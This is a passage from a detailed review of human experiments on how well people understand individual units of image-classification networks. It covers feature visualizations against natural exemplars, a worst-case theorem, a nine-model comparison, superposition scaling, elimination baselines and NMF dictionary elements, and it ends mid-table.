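The team chose ten labels at random and made ten feature visualizations for each. In every layer, they ranked each image's activations and calculated how similar the rankings were for pairs of images. They rescaled the results so that 1 was the average similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 was the similarity between photographs with different labels.

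Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the similarity between synthetic images and photographs with the same label was close to 0. A photograph of a cat produced activations about as similar to those for a cat visualization as to those for a photograph of an airplane. The similarity rose only in the last third. Unfamiliarity alone does not seem to explain the difference, because photographs from two other datasets, one of which contained no objects from the ImageNet labels, still produced more similar activations within a label than synthetic images and photographs did, except in the last few layers.

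Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualizations do not explain how networks process natural images, but their evidence better supports a narrower conclusion. They tested only output units in one network with one visualization method, and similar activations are only indirect evidence that images are processed along the same path. Some difference in early layers is also harmless, since a drawing of a cat can show what a cat looks like without a photograph's colors and textures. But the differences extended into layers whose units respond to parts of objects, where a good picture of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one.

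An image could pass this test without isolating what causes a unit to respond. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network trained on photographs of cows in fields. A realistic synthetic image of a cow on grass would pass, but a viewer might wrongly conclude that the unit responds to cows. Natural exemplars pass almost by definition, because they are photographs.

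The team recommends using feature visualizations to form ideas about a unit, not to confirm them, and always combining them with other evidence such as natural exemplars. This is sensible advice for researchers, who can test their ideas further. But participants in the occlusion experiment did no better with both kinds of image than with one.

### Why knowing the extremes is not enough

Geirhos and colleagues also asked whether a better version of the method could guarantee reliable predictions. They treated a unit as a function f that assigns each image x an activation between 0 and 1. An ideal feature visualization supplies the images with the lowest and highest activations, along with those two activation values. The viewer may use any rule to turn this information into predictions for other images.

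A viewer can always predict the midpoint between the lowest and highest activation, f_min and f_max. This prediction is never wrong by more than half the range:

error ≤ (f_max − f_min) / 2

The theorem is that no rule can guarantee a smaller maximum error for neural networks in general. The proof uses a line of images that changes gradually from the least activating image to the most activating one. One unit stays at its minimum until halfway along the line and then rises to its maximum. Another starts rising at the beginning of the line, reaches its maximum halfway and stays there. Both have the same extreme images and the same extreme activations, so their ideal visualizations are identical. But at the halfway image, one is at its minimum and the other is at its maximum, so any prediction for that image must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

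In the same example, the viewer cannot reliably tell even whether the halfway image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Restricting f to functions that only rise, or that consist of straight pieces, does not help. A guarantee is possible only under very strong assumptions, such as the viewer knowing that the activation can change only slowly as the image changes. Geirhos and colleagues note that similar results hold for a handful of the photographs that activate the unit most, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer them to feature visualizations.

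The theorem is compatible with the experiments, in which people used feature visualizations to predict activations better than chance, because it concerns the worst case. For every unit a person predicts correctly, there could be another unit with the same visualization that the same person would get wrong. This does not imply that trained networks contain both kinds of unit equally often. People probably assume that an image which shares visible features with the strongly activating references will also activate the unit strongly. If training tends to produce units for which this is true, people will usually be right, though this isn't guaranteed. The task in the first experiments was also easier than the one the theorem covers, because the query images came only from the two ends of the activation range.

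How often training produces such predictable units is an open question. The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to understand, and Geirhos and colleagues tested this with human interpretability scores for 84 GoogLeNet units. They started from strongly activating photographs, optimized them further, and measured how sharply the optimization path turned from step to step. Units with straighter paths over the first few steps tended to have higher scores (a rank correlation of −0.36 between turning angle and score). A second measure, how far the whole path strayed from a straight line, had no relationship with the scores. The team described the evidence as preliminary.

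## Are the units of larger and newer models easier to interpret?

Most of the experiments described so far tested GoogLeNet, a small network from 2014. Vision models have since become much larger, and developers train some on hundreds of times as many images. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether single units had also become easier to interpret. They ran the forced-choice task on nine models and found that none of the newer ones was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

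### Why scale might help

The team had two reasons to expect an improvement. The first is that models trained on larger datasets tend to agree more with people about individual images, including the ones they get wrong. This might be because they rely on the same features as people, such as the shape of a cow instead of the grass under it. If so, people should find their units easier to recognize. But agreement with people doesn't guarantee recognizable units. A person and a network can both fail on a blurry photograph without having anything else in common, and a network could combine many strange features into a sensible decision.

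The other reason is that a larger network has more units, so it should need less superposition, and more of its units should respond to only one thing. This assumes that the number of features stays about the same, but a larger network may use its additional units to represent more features, and mix those as well.

### The nine models

GoogLeNet is the smallest of the nine models, with 6.8 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The largest is ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network from 2022 with 89 million parameters. ResNet-50, WideResNet-50 and DenseNet-201 are older convolutional networks, and ViT-B is a vision transformer.

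The other three are variants of these models. CLIP ResNet-50 and CLIP ViT-B were trained to match 400 million images with their captions, while the ordinary versions were trained on about 1 million labeled ImageNet photographs. The robust ResNet-50 was trained on images with small changes chosen to make it fail, a method called adversarial training.

The models allow several comparisons, but most pairs differ in more than one way:

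| Models | Intended difference | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet and ConvNeXt-B | 6.8 or 89 million parameters | Almost everything else about the design and training |
| ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 | Wider layers, and so more parameters | Little else in the design |
| ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 | 1 million or 400 million training images | Training task and type of images |
| ViT-B and CLIP ViT-B | 1 million or 400 million training images | Training task and type of images |
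| ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B | Transformer or convolutional design | Details of training |
| ResNet-50 and robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial training | Little else in the design |

ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50 are the only pair of models that differ almost only in size. Comparing them is also the most direct test of the superposition argument, because wider layers give a network more units to represent its features separately.

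### Choosing units and tuning the synthetic images

The team tested 84 random units per model. Convolutional networks usually have more units in their later layers, so drawing from all units equally would have sampled mostly from those layers. The team instead drew a layer at random and then a unit from that layer, so a model's score is closer to an average over its layers than over all its units.

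In most of the convolutional networks, the team tested units from convolutional layers, normalization layers (which rescale the output of other layers), and the outputs of larger blocks. They left out the very first convolutional layers, whose filters are simple enough to inspect directly. In GoogLeNet, they tested only the last layers of each module, as in the earlier experiments, and in the vision transformers, only the feedforward layers. These differences in the kinds of unit tested may have helped GoogLeNet a little, since later automatic scores were slightly lower for normalization layers than for convolutional ones.

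For each model and kind of reference image, 63 crowd workers passed the quality checks and completed 40 trials each, giving 2,520 answers. No one took part more than once, so the scores of different models come from different people.

Making comparable synthetic images was harder, because the best settings sometimes differed even between two units in the same layer. To set the strength of the diversity term for each unit, the computer multiplied it by 10 until the images no longer activated the unit strongly enough, then narrowed down the value in six more attempts. The number of steps also varied, with a minimum of 2,500. The computer stopped once the gradient, averaged over many recent steps, was no longer shrinking.

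One set of synthetic images took 2 to 90 minutes to generate on a graphics processor. The team could not reconsider every other choice in the method for generating them, so GoogLeNet may have kept some advantage in the comparison of synthetic images.

The two vision transformers had no synthetic condition because the recipe produced no coherent images for them. Other researchers had published a version for transformers that seemed to work, but one of its steps adds a large amount of noise to the image. Zimmermann and colleagues considered this close to a random search for activating images. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again.

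### Scores with natural exemplars

With natural exemplars, participants chose correctly in about 80% of trials for every model, close to the 84% that crowd workers reached with GoogLeNet in 2021. ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the most recent designs, scored lower than GoogLeNet.

The differences between models were small. After correcting for the 36 pairwise comparisons among the nine models, the team found no significant difference for most pairs. They concluded that no two models differed in a practically relevant way, including ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50. Extra width did not noticeably help, contrary to the prediction based on superposition.

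But the study could have missed modest differences. In the team's pilot, the scores of units within a model had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so with 84 units per model, the margin of error for the difference between two models is about 4.5 percentage points. At the strictest level of the correction for 36 comparisons, a difference has to be roughly 7 points to count as significant. The team considered a difference of 10 points practically relevant, and the study was large enough to detect most differences of that size.

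Some published summaries make stronger claims than these results support. The abstract suggests that modern models sacrifice interpretability for accuracy, and Zimmermann and colleagues write on the project page that GoogLeNet is still more interpretable than eight state-of-the-art models. GoogLeNet's lead over ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B hints at a decline in interpretability, but small and mostly nonsignificant differences between nine models can't establish a general trend.

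Stronger support for a decline in interpretability came later, from automatic scores rather than human experiments. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) scored 835 models, and GoogLeNet ranked first. They described the earlier comparison as "a noisy average over a few units for a few models".

The scores of about 80% all come from the easiest version of the task, which uses query images from the extremes of each unit's range. Scores fell sharply when the query images were less extreme.

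### What the result says about size

The study found no benefit from scale, even though its largest model had 13 times as many parameters as its smallest and the CLIP models were trained on about 400 times as many images as the others. It did not show that scale makes units harder to interpret, because the models that scored below GoogLeNet also differ from it in design and training, and any of these differences could explain their lower scores.

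The same problem makes it hard to rule out a benefit. In the comparison of GoogLeNet with ConvNeXt-B, some newer design choice might cancel out a small benefit of size. In the CLIP pairs, the larger dataset might help while the different training task hurts. The comparison of ResNet-50 with WideResNet-50 avoids most of this problem, but it is a single pair of fairly small models.

The study also did not include any very large models. The largest vision model at the time had 22 billion parameters, about 250 times as many as ConvNeXt-B, and its developers had not released it. Given the trends they had seen, Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that testing more models would drastically change the results. This is a reasonable guess, but nine models with at most 89 million parameters provide little evidence about a model with billions.

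Later experiments with people provide more evidence about the effects of training than about those of size. In 2026, Colin and colleagues compared models of matching size and found that general-purpose foundation models were less interpretable than models trained on labeled images.

### Photographs and synthetic images across models

Natural exemplars helped participants more than feature visualizations in all seven models that the team tested with both, so the result of the first experiments was not peculiar to GoogLeNet. In a plot by Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, the average scores with feature visualizations lie between about 55% and 75%. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, they knew it in about 10% to 50% of these trials, compared with about 60% of trials with natural exemplars.

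Participants were also more confident with photographs than with synthetic images, for all models. High-confidence answers were correct more often than low-confidence ones for almost every model with photographs, but for two models at most with synthetic images. People who looked at synthetic images apparently had little idea of when they had understood a unit.

Adversarial training made a substantial difference to the synthetic images, as researchers had expected. A network that has learned to resist small, misleading changes should respond less to noise, so its synthetic images should be more coherent.

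Participants scored significantly higher with synthetic images for the robust ResNet-50 than for the ordinary one or any other model except GoogLeNet. But even for the robust model, photographs were far more helpful.

The robust model had no comparable advantage with photographs. Adversarial training seems to have made the units easier to visualize but not much easier to understand from examples. A method for training more interpretable networks may therefore improve the visualizations without making it clearer what the units respond to.

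### Accuracy and human-like decisions

The nine models' accuracy on ImageNet photographs ranges from about 60% to about 85%. More accurate models had lower interpretability scores with synthetic images, but neither higher nor lower scores with natural exemplars.

This decline comes from only seven models, and two of them may account for much of it. GoogLeNet and the robust ResNet-50 did best with synthetic images, and both are among the less accurate models. GoogLeNet's images were made with a recipe developed for it, and the robust ResNet-50 was trained adversarially, which improves the images but usually lowers accuracy somewhat. Neither explanation implies that accuracy itself makes units harder to visualize.

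To test whether models that make more human-like decisions have units that people find easier to understand, the team used a published benchmark that ranks models by how closely their behavior matches people's on the same images. As with accuracy, a higher rank did not go with a higher interpretability score among these models, for either kind of reference image.

### What makes some units easier than others?

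Interpretability varied much more between units within a single model than it did between models on average. The team therefore looked for properties that could predict which units are easy to interpret. They measured each relationship with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two properties put the units in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if they are reversed.

The table gives Zimmermann and colleagues' correlations between the interpretability score with natural exemplars and three other properties. Asterisks mark statistically significant values. For layer position, the team first averaged the unit scores within each layer.

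| Model | Later position in the network | Sparser activation | Higher score with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.37* |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.17 | 0.34* | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 0.09 | 0.29* | 0.27* |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 0.39* | 0.40* | 0.11 |
| WideResNet-50 | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.46* |
| ViT-B | 0.26 | 0.19 | not tested |
| CLIP ViT-B | 0.64* | 0.17 | not tested |
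| ConvNeXt-B | −0.09 | 0.10 | 0.31* |

In most models, units in later layers were not clearly easier or harder to interpret than units in earlier ones, but in the two CLIP models, later layers scored higher. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to interpret and earlier layers harder. The training task could also be the cause, since only the CLIP models learned from captions. A network trained to match images with captions might develop units in its last layers for things that people commonly name.

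The CLIP ResNet-50's overall score probably somewhat understates how easy a randomly chosen unit in the network is to interpret. The team sampled layers equally, but later layers, whose units tend to be easier, usually contain more units.

**Sparseness.** A unit that stays inactive for most photographs may respond to something specific, which people might find easier to recognize. The team measured sparseness as the share of images for which a unit's activation grid contained no positive value. They reported no strong relationship between sparseness and interpretability.

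The correlations in the table between sparseness and the interpretability score are positive for eight of the nine models and significant for three. An alternative measure, the average share of non-positive values in the grid, was significantly related to the score for the CLIP ResNet-50 (0.31) and ViT-B (0.22). Sparser units seem slightly easier to interpret in some models. But even the highest correlation, 0.40, leaves most of the variation between units unexplained, so sparseness is a poor predictor of how easy a particular unit is to interpret.

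People might also find a feature more easily if the unit responds to one spot in the image instead of a large area. The team measured the local contrast in the grid of activations for the seven convolutional networks. The correlations between this contrast and the interpretability score ranged from −0.24 to 0.14. Only the −0.24, for ResNet-50, was significant, and it is in the opposite direction from the one expected. With seven models, one such result could easily be due to chance.

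Units that were easy to interpret with photographs were only sometimes easy to interpret with synthetic images. The correlations between the two sets of scores range from 0.11 to 0.46. Measurement error explains part of this mismatch, because each score rests on just 30 answers. But even with that error, the correlations should be around 0.7 if the underlying scores matched perfectly, assuming units vary as much as they did in the pilot. A low score with one kind of image therefore doesn't show that a unit is incomprehensible, since another explanation might work better.

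The team published the answers as a dataset, *ImageNet Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), or IMI, so that others could look for better predictors. It includes the query and reference images for 767 units, along with participants' choices, confidence ratings and reaction times.

### Do larger networks have less superposition?

*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why additional units may not raise the average score. It covers vision models with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters, so its smallest models are about as large as the largest in the nine-model study.

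They looked for units that recur in independently trained models. To find them, they showed the same 50,000 images to two models and calculated how closely the activations of every unit in one model followed those of every unit in the other. Two units counted as a match if each was the other's closest counterpart. The number of matches, R, grew with the number of units in the models, N, according to a power law:

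R = c · N^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

Here c is a constant that depends on the models compared. Because α is less than 1, larger models have more shared units but a smaller proportion of them. The largest vision models in the study had about 15 times as many units as the smallest. By this formula, they should have 4 to 7 times as many shared units, and their proportion of shared units should be 26% to 44% of that in the smallest models. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no such trend.

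Dravid and colleagues then used the AI model GPT-5.4 to judge whether each unit responded to one coherent visual feature. They tested 500 shared units and 500 others in CLIP models of each size, giving GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each unit, with maps of where the unit was active. As the models grew, the share of units judged coherent rose among the shared units and fell among the others.

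They explain this with a simple model of how a network divides its capacity. Features are ranked by importance, and the importance of the feature at rank r is proportional to r^(−β), where β is greater than 1. The quantity s_r describes how cleanly one unit captures that feature, compared with other features mixed into the same unit. The network then chooses these values to

maximize Σ w_r · log(1 + s_r), subject to Σ s_r ≤ κN

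where w_r is the feature's importance and κN is a budget that grows with the number of units. The logarithm means that separating a badly mixed feature brings a larger gain than further cleaning up one that is already clear. In the best solution, only features above a certain rank get a unit largely to themselves, and the number of these features grows in proportion to N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of units. Part of any additional capacity goes toward making the most important features even cleaner. The measured values of α correspond to a β between about 1.4 and 2.

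This account contradicts the simple version of the superposition argument, in which a larger network gradually runs out of features to mix. But it assumes that a network of any size represents more features than it has units. The power law and the growing difference between the two groups of units are consistent with this assumption but don't prove it. An AI model also made the judgments of coherence, and Dravid and colleagues advise reading them only as relative trends.

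If the pattern holds for human judgments too, it would help explain why model size had so little effect on average scores. A random sample of 84 units from a larger model would contain fewer of the shared units, so the model's average could stay the same or fall even as its clearest units became easier to understand.

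## Does picking the right image show that a person understands the unit?

In the nine-model study, participants who saw natural exemplars chose the right photograph in about 80% of trials, but this may not mean that they understood most of the units. All the query images came from the extremes of each unit's activation range, so participants might not do as well with ordinary photographs. They could also sometimes reach the right answer by ruling out the wrong one, without knowing what the unit responds to.

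### How extreme the images were

The strongly activating query images ranked between 181st and 200th among the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set, in the top 0.016%. The weakly activating ones were just as close to the bottom. A high score therefore shows that people can tell a photograph near the very top from one near the very bottom, but not how they would judge the more than 99.9% of photographs in between.

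Zimmermann and colleagues defended the task by saying that it closely mirrors how researchers use mechanistic interpretability in practice. This is fair, since researchers often name a unit after looking at its top images, but a name like "feather detector" is supposed to describe how the unit behaves in general. Borowski and colleagues mention a related criticism that a synthetic image made to maximize a unit's activation may never show another feature that brings the unit to only 70% of its maximum.

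### Harder versions of the task

Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme query images to find out how much people understand beyond the extremes. The reference images still came from the ends of the range, so participants saw the same kind of explanation as before.

The table shows the approximate ranks of the strongly activating query images, assuming 1.28 million photographs. The weakly activating query images similarly came from positions progressively further from the bottom of the ranking.

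| Version | Percentile of the strongly activating query image | Approximate rank |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Above 99.98 | 181 to 200 |
| Medium | 99 | 12,800 |
| Hard | 95 | 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85 | 192,000 |

Zimmermann and colleagues describe the drop in accuracy from the easy to the medium version as drastic, though they plotted the scores without giving numbers. With natural exemplars, accuracy fell sharply for both networks and kept falling as the task became harder. With feature visualizations, accuracy in the medium version fell almost to the 50% expected from guessing, and the team did not test them further.

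The team called the medium version only slightly harder, which is true in the sense that its strongly activating image still activates the unit more than 99% of photographs do. But that image is more than 60 times as far from the top of the ranking as the previous version's. People who had seen feature visualizations could apparently recognize little beyond the most extreme images.

Almost every unit became harder to predict as the query images became less extreme, some much more so than others. A high score on the easy version of the task did not reliably predict a high score on the harder ones. Researchers who use the easy version to find a network's most understandable units may therefore choose units that people understand only for extreme images.

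Some of this reshuffling is probably noise. If a unit's true score is 80% in one version and 65% in another, and each is measured from 30 answers, chance alone can easily move the measured drop by 20 percentage points in either direction. Some units at the top of the easy ranking also got there partly by luck, and would tend to score lower in any new test. Because of an oversight, only 63 of the 80 units were the same at every level of difficulty. Accuracy still fell quickly among those 63, so the change of units doesn't explain the overall drop.

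### Do the harder versions ask a different question?

A person may understand a unit well and still struggle with the harder versions of the task. A unit's activation is an average over the whole image, so a small, perfect feather in one corner might activate a feather unit about as much as a large bush with a vaguely feathery texture. Someone who knows that the unit responds to feathers would recognize the image with the feather but could easily miss the one with the bush.

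Zimmermann and colleagues considered a more specific objection. A unit's activations might form several separate groups, with a small peak at the very top, and each group might reflect a different kind of behavior. The reference images would then all come from the top group and the harder query images from another. The test would be unfair because participants would have to predict one behavior from pictures of a different one.

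In reply, the team showed that the activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly. Less extreme query images therefore belong to the same group as the most extreme ones, and the team expected the unit to behave similarly for both.

This reply has two weaknesses. The published plots cover 15 random units from GoogLeNet, which was not one of the two networks in this experiment. A single peak can also combine different behaviors. For example, two equally large, bell-shaped groups with the same spread merge into one peak unless their averages are more than two standard deviations apart, so a unit that responds strongly to cats and somewhat less strongly to cars could easily produce a smooth curve.

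Rare features are another problem. Each of ImageNet's 1,000 labels covers about 0.1% of the photographs, so if a unit responds to something that appears only in photographs with three of these labels, at most about 0.3% of all photographs contain it. The query images in the medium version would probably not contain it, so participants would have to guess which of two irrelevant photographs activates the unit more. The few photographs with the feature would hardly be visible in a plot of all the activations.

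So the harder versions may well be an unfair test of whether people have recognized a unit's main feature, but they do test whether people can predict the unit's behavior more generally. The results suggest that people mostly can't, which matters because the network also uses moderate activations. The results also fit the theorem by Geirhos and colleagues that two units with the same extremes can behave very differently in between.

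The experiment can't show why people failed. The units may follow no recognizable rule in the middle of their range, or the reference images may have given too little information about that part of the range. Reference images from the whole range would help separate these explanations, but the team took them only from the extremes.

### Choosing by elimination

A participant who must choose between two images can answer correctly by ruling out the wrong one. Colin and colleagues illustrate this with a trial from the nine-model study. The weakly activating references make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant can reject the query image that resembles them and pick the other, even though it is hard to say what the strongly activating references have in common.

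*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) explains why such trials are common. The experimenters choose images from all of ImageNet, which covers many kinds of animals and objects. A unit that responds to fish scales will have fish at the top of its ranking and perhaps dogs at the bottom. A participant choosing between a fish and a dog can then pick the right image by type of animal, without considering scales.

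Participants in the first experiments had already described this strategy. Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how well people could possibly do, so the strategy was not a flaw in those experiments. It becomes a problem when researchers use such scores to measure how well people understand what a unit responds to.

Elimination may also require some understanding of the unit. The lowest activations are often far below zero, which means that something in those photographs lowers the unit's activation. A participant who notices that corn does this has learned something true about the unit. But many networks set negative values to zero before passing them on, so the next layer receives the same value whether the activation was slightly or far below zero. In these networks, knowing what lowers the activation most is of little use for understanding what the unit contributes.

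### How far elimination alone can take people

In their 2026 control experiment, Colin and colleagues replaced the strongly activating references with uninformative photographs from the middle of the ranking (around rank 25,000 of 50,000). Participants should have scored about 50% if the task measured only how well people understand the strongly activating images.

The team ran this control on two models from the nine-model study, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/32. For ResNet-50, 62 participants answered 60.0% of 2,480 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%). For ViT-B/32, 46 participants answered 53.6% of 1,840 trials correctly (95% confidence interval 51.3% to 55.9%). Both scores are significantly above 50%.

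The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow. They match a calculation that treats every answer as independent, but each participant gave 40 answers, and answers about the same unit are likely to be similar. This hardly matters for ResNet-50, whose result is far from 50%, but the result for ViT-B/32 is less certain.

If participants guessed whenever they couldn't find the answer by elimination, they found it by elimination in about 20% of trials for ResNet-50 and 7% for ViT-B/32. By the same calculation, the ordinary scores of 83% and 80% correspond to knowing the answer in 66% and 60% of trials. Elimination therefore explains less than half of people's success with the real reference images.

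The control may not measure exactly how much elimination contributes to an ordinary trial. Participants who see a clear pattern in the strongly activating references may not look at the others, so elimination might matter less in ordinary trials than the control suggests. But some participants in the control probably tried to match the query images to the uninformative photographs, which would have lowered their scores, and elimination might have worked better without that distraction.

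### Which model comes out ahead?

When comparing models, the difference between the two baselines matters more than how high they are. Zimmermann and colleagues compared each model's score with the 50% they expected for a "random black box". But if elimination is easier for some models than for others, the same score can reflect different amounts of understanding.

Colin and colleagues subtracted each model's baseline from its score in the nine-model study, which reversed the order of ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 had the higher score but was only 23 points above its baseline. Colin and colleagues report that ViT-B/32 was 27 points above its own, though the published percentages give 26.4.

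Another reasonable correction, besides subtraction, is to calculate what share of the possible improvement each model's participants achieved. This accounts for the fact that a model with a higher baseline has less room to improve. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points, and ViT-B/32 could gain at most 46.4. Colin and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it follows from a simple extension of the knows-or-guesses estimate.

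Suppose that a participant recognizes the unit's feature in a share k of the trials and does as well as the control group in the rest. If b is the baseline and s the ordinary score, then

s = k + (1 − k) · b, and so k = (s − b) / (1 − b)

For ResNet-50, k is 0.23 / 0.40 = 0.575. For ViT-B/32, it is 0.264 / 0.464 = 0.569.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the nine-model study | 83% | 80% |
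| Baseline in the control | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Points above the baseline | 23.0 | 26.4 |
| Share of the room above the baseline | 0.575 | 0.569 |

ResNet-50 leads by three points before any correction, ViT-B/32 leads by about three after subtraction, and the two nearly tie after division. The better correction depends on how understanding and elimination combine. Division assumes that elimination works equally often whether or not the participant recognizes the feature. Subtraction assumes that understanding adds the same number of points regardless of the baseline, and nobody has tested either assumption.

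The numbers are also too uncertain to support any of these rankings. In the nine-model study, the margin of error for the difference between two models was about 4.5 points, and including the two baselines raises it to more than 5. Both the original lead and the reversed lead are smaller than this margin.

Repeating the measurement on one model can change its score by more than the difference between the two models. In the 2024 study, Colin and colleagues ran the ordinary task on ResNet-50 again, with almost the same units, and participants scored 78.8 ± 1.5%. The score in the nine-model study, which they had read off a plot, was 83.0 ± 2.0%, and they reasonably considered that result reproduced. With a score of 78.8%, ResNet-50 would be only 18.8 points above its baseline, and its share of the possible improvement over the baseline would fall from 0.575 to 0.47.

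The control is therefore a good reason to distrust small differences between models, but not to believe that ViT-B/32 is easier to interpret than ResNet-50. The other seven models in the study have no measured baseline. If their baselines differ as much as those of these two models, by more than six points, elimination could explain most of the differences in the original comparison.

Baselines may also differ between units. If a unit's weakly activating photographs all show the same kind of object, people can easily eliminate the wrong answer, so the unit could get a high score even if its strongly activating photographs have nothing obvious in common. This could be another reason why some units that seem easy to interpret become harder when the query images are less extreme, since the wrong answer also becomes harder to spot.

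But elimination probably can't explain most of the overall drop in the harder versions. If participants recognized ResNet-50's features as often as before (k = 0.575) but could no longer eliminate anything, their score would fall by only about four points, from 83% to about 79%.

Experimenters can make elimination harder by choosing better contrast images. In the 2024 study, Colin and colleagues tried weakly activating photographs from the same categories as the strongly activating ones, but after looking through the trials, they judged that this only partly solved the problem. In 2026, they asked people to point to a feature or describe it instead of choosing between two images.

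### Do people know when they are right?

Confidence ratings can also help show whether a participant who answered correctly knew the answer or guessed. If participants knew the answer in some trials, guessed in the others, and could tell which was which, nearly all their confident answers and about half their unconfident ones would be correct.

In the IMI data, participants' confidence correlated with their accuracy for almost every model when they saw natural exemplars, but for at most two models when they saw feature visualizations. Participants learned after each trial whether they were right, which gave them some opportunity to adjust their confidence, but each trial involved a new unit.

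This is a practical problem for anyone who studies a network through feature visualizations. Researchers usually get no feedback when they look at these images, so they have to rely on a feeling of having understood them, and that feeling was unreliable in these experiments.

The comparison may understate how well people can judge their own answers. Some people give high confidence ratings to everything and others are cautious, and this may have nothing to do with their accuracy. When researchers pool many participants' answers, these differences can hide a tendency for each person to be more confident when right. But the same should apply to natural exemplars, where the relationship between confidence and accuracy was still visible.

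Even with natural exemplars, confident and correct answers don't prove that people understood the unit. Someone who sees at once that a photograph of corn belongs with the weakly activating references can confidently choose the other image by elimination. Confidence ratings can help distinguish knowledge from guessing, but they don't show whether a person recognized the unit's feature or only ruled out the alternative.

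Borowski and colleagues also checked whether participants gave the same answer twice. At the end of their first experiment, they repeated six trials for each kind of reference, including some in which the participant had been very confident and some in which they had been less so. Participants mostly repeated their choices when they had natural or synthetic references, but less often when they had none. This suggests that the references gave them a definite idea about the unit, though not necessarily a correct one. With synthetic references, accuracy was slightly lower the second time.

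Picking the right image is weak evidence that a person understands the unit, because many participants said they remembered the repeated trials, and they had already seen the right answers. Memory probably also explains why accuracy rose most in the trials without references, where participants had no other information to use.

Confidence can also be misleading in comparisons between models. In a 2026 study of six models, Colin and colleagues asked people to describe features in their own words and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Average confidence was highest for DINOv2, a general-purpose model trained without labels, but different people's descriptions of the same feature agreed least for that model.

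## Are combinations of units easier to interpret than single units?

Nearly all of these experiments test single units. If superposition is right, this can make a network look harder to understand than it is, and can rank networks incorrectly by interpretability. Suppose two networks have learned the same hundred features, all easy to recognize. One network gives every feature its own unit, while the other spreads each feature over several units that also respond to other things. Participants would do well on the first network's units and badly on the second's, although someone who knew the right combinations could understand both networks equally well.

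Units that respond to several patterns can also seem easier to interpret than they are, because the trials may show only the pattern that activates the unit most strongly.

Colin and colleagues tested whether people find learned combinations of units clearer than single units, in a study first posted in November 2024 and revised in March 2026. The revised version covers three experiments with 481 participants and 16,835 responses. In all three, participants scored 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the combinations.

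### How the team found the combinations

The team used non-negative matrix factorization, or NMF. It starts from a table A of activations, with one row for each image (or part of an image) and one column for each unit. All the numbers must be zero or positive, as they are in many networks after the step that sets negative values to zero. The method then looks for two smaller tables, F and D, whose product is as close as possible to A:

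minimize Σ (A − F·D)², with no negative numbers in F or D

Each row of D is a dictionary element, with one weight per unit. Each row of F corresponds to one image and gives how much of each element to combine to best reproduce that image's activations.

In an invented example with three units, a photograph of a cat produces the activations (2, 3, 0), a photograph of a car produces (2, 0, 3), and a photograph of a cat on a car produces (4, 3, 3). The first unit responds equally to cats and cars. NMF can reproduce all three sets of activations exactly with two elements, (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). The cat photograph matches the first element, the car photograph matches the second, and the third photograph is the sum of the two. A researcher who ranks photographs by the amount of the first element will find only photographs with cats at the top.

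Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) doesn't allow negative numbers, so its elements can add up but never cancel out, and it tends to find parts of things. Principal component analysis (PCA) looks for the directions in which activations vary most. It does allow negative numbers, so it might describe a cat as an average image plus some fur minus some wheels. Clustering puts each image into a single group. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes NMF as a middle ground between the two. NMF reproduces activations less accurately than PCA, but its elements don't have to be at right angles to one another. This suits superposition, in which a layer holds more features than it has units, because that many features can't all be at right angles.

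### Matching an element to each unit

Colin and colleagues tested 80 units per network. For each unit, they learned a separate dictionary of ten elements, meant to recover the patterns that the unit mixes together. They expected ten to be more than enough, with the spare elements absorbing noise.

The team compared the unit with whichever of the ten elements was active most often. A randomly chosen element might have been noise. Choosing the element with the most influence on the network's output would have favored the elements, because the team had not chosen the units that way.

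An element could be easy to interpret and still play no part in the network's decisions. To check this, the team slightly changed the amount of each element in the 300 images that activated it most, measured how sensitive the network's output was, and compared the result with the same measurement for the matching unit. In ResNet-50, the average difference was 0.0002, which is not significant (p = .36). In VGG16, an older convolutional network, the elements were slightly more important than the units, by 0.002 (p = .001). The elements therefore seem to matter to these networks about as much as the units do.

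### Three experiments

The first experiment used the standard task on ResNet-50, with nine strongly and nine weakly activating photographs as references. Each participant saw only units or only elements, and the team prepared ten trials for each. They recruited 481 native English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Of these, 392 passed the checks by getting at least 5 of 9 practice trials and 4 of 5 obvious trials right.

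The second experiment repeated the comparison with different contrast images, so that participants couldn't succeed by ruling out the wrong kind of object. The team looked up the ImageNet labels of the strongly activating references and searched the 400 least activating photographs for nine with the same labels. If they found fewer than nine, they searched broader categories, in up to four rounds. They found enough photographs for all but one unit, which they dropped along with its element. The third experiment used the same procedure on VGG16.

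| Experiment | Network | Contrast images | Single units | Dictionary elements | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | ResNet-50 | Any category | 78.8 ± 1.5% | 83.5 ± 1.4% | 4.7 |
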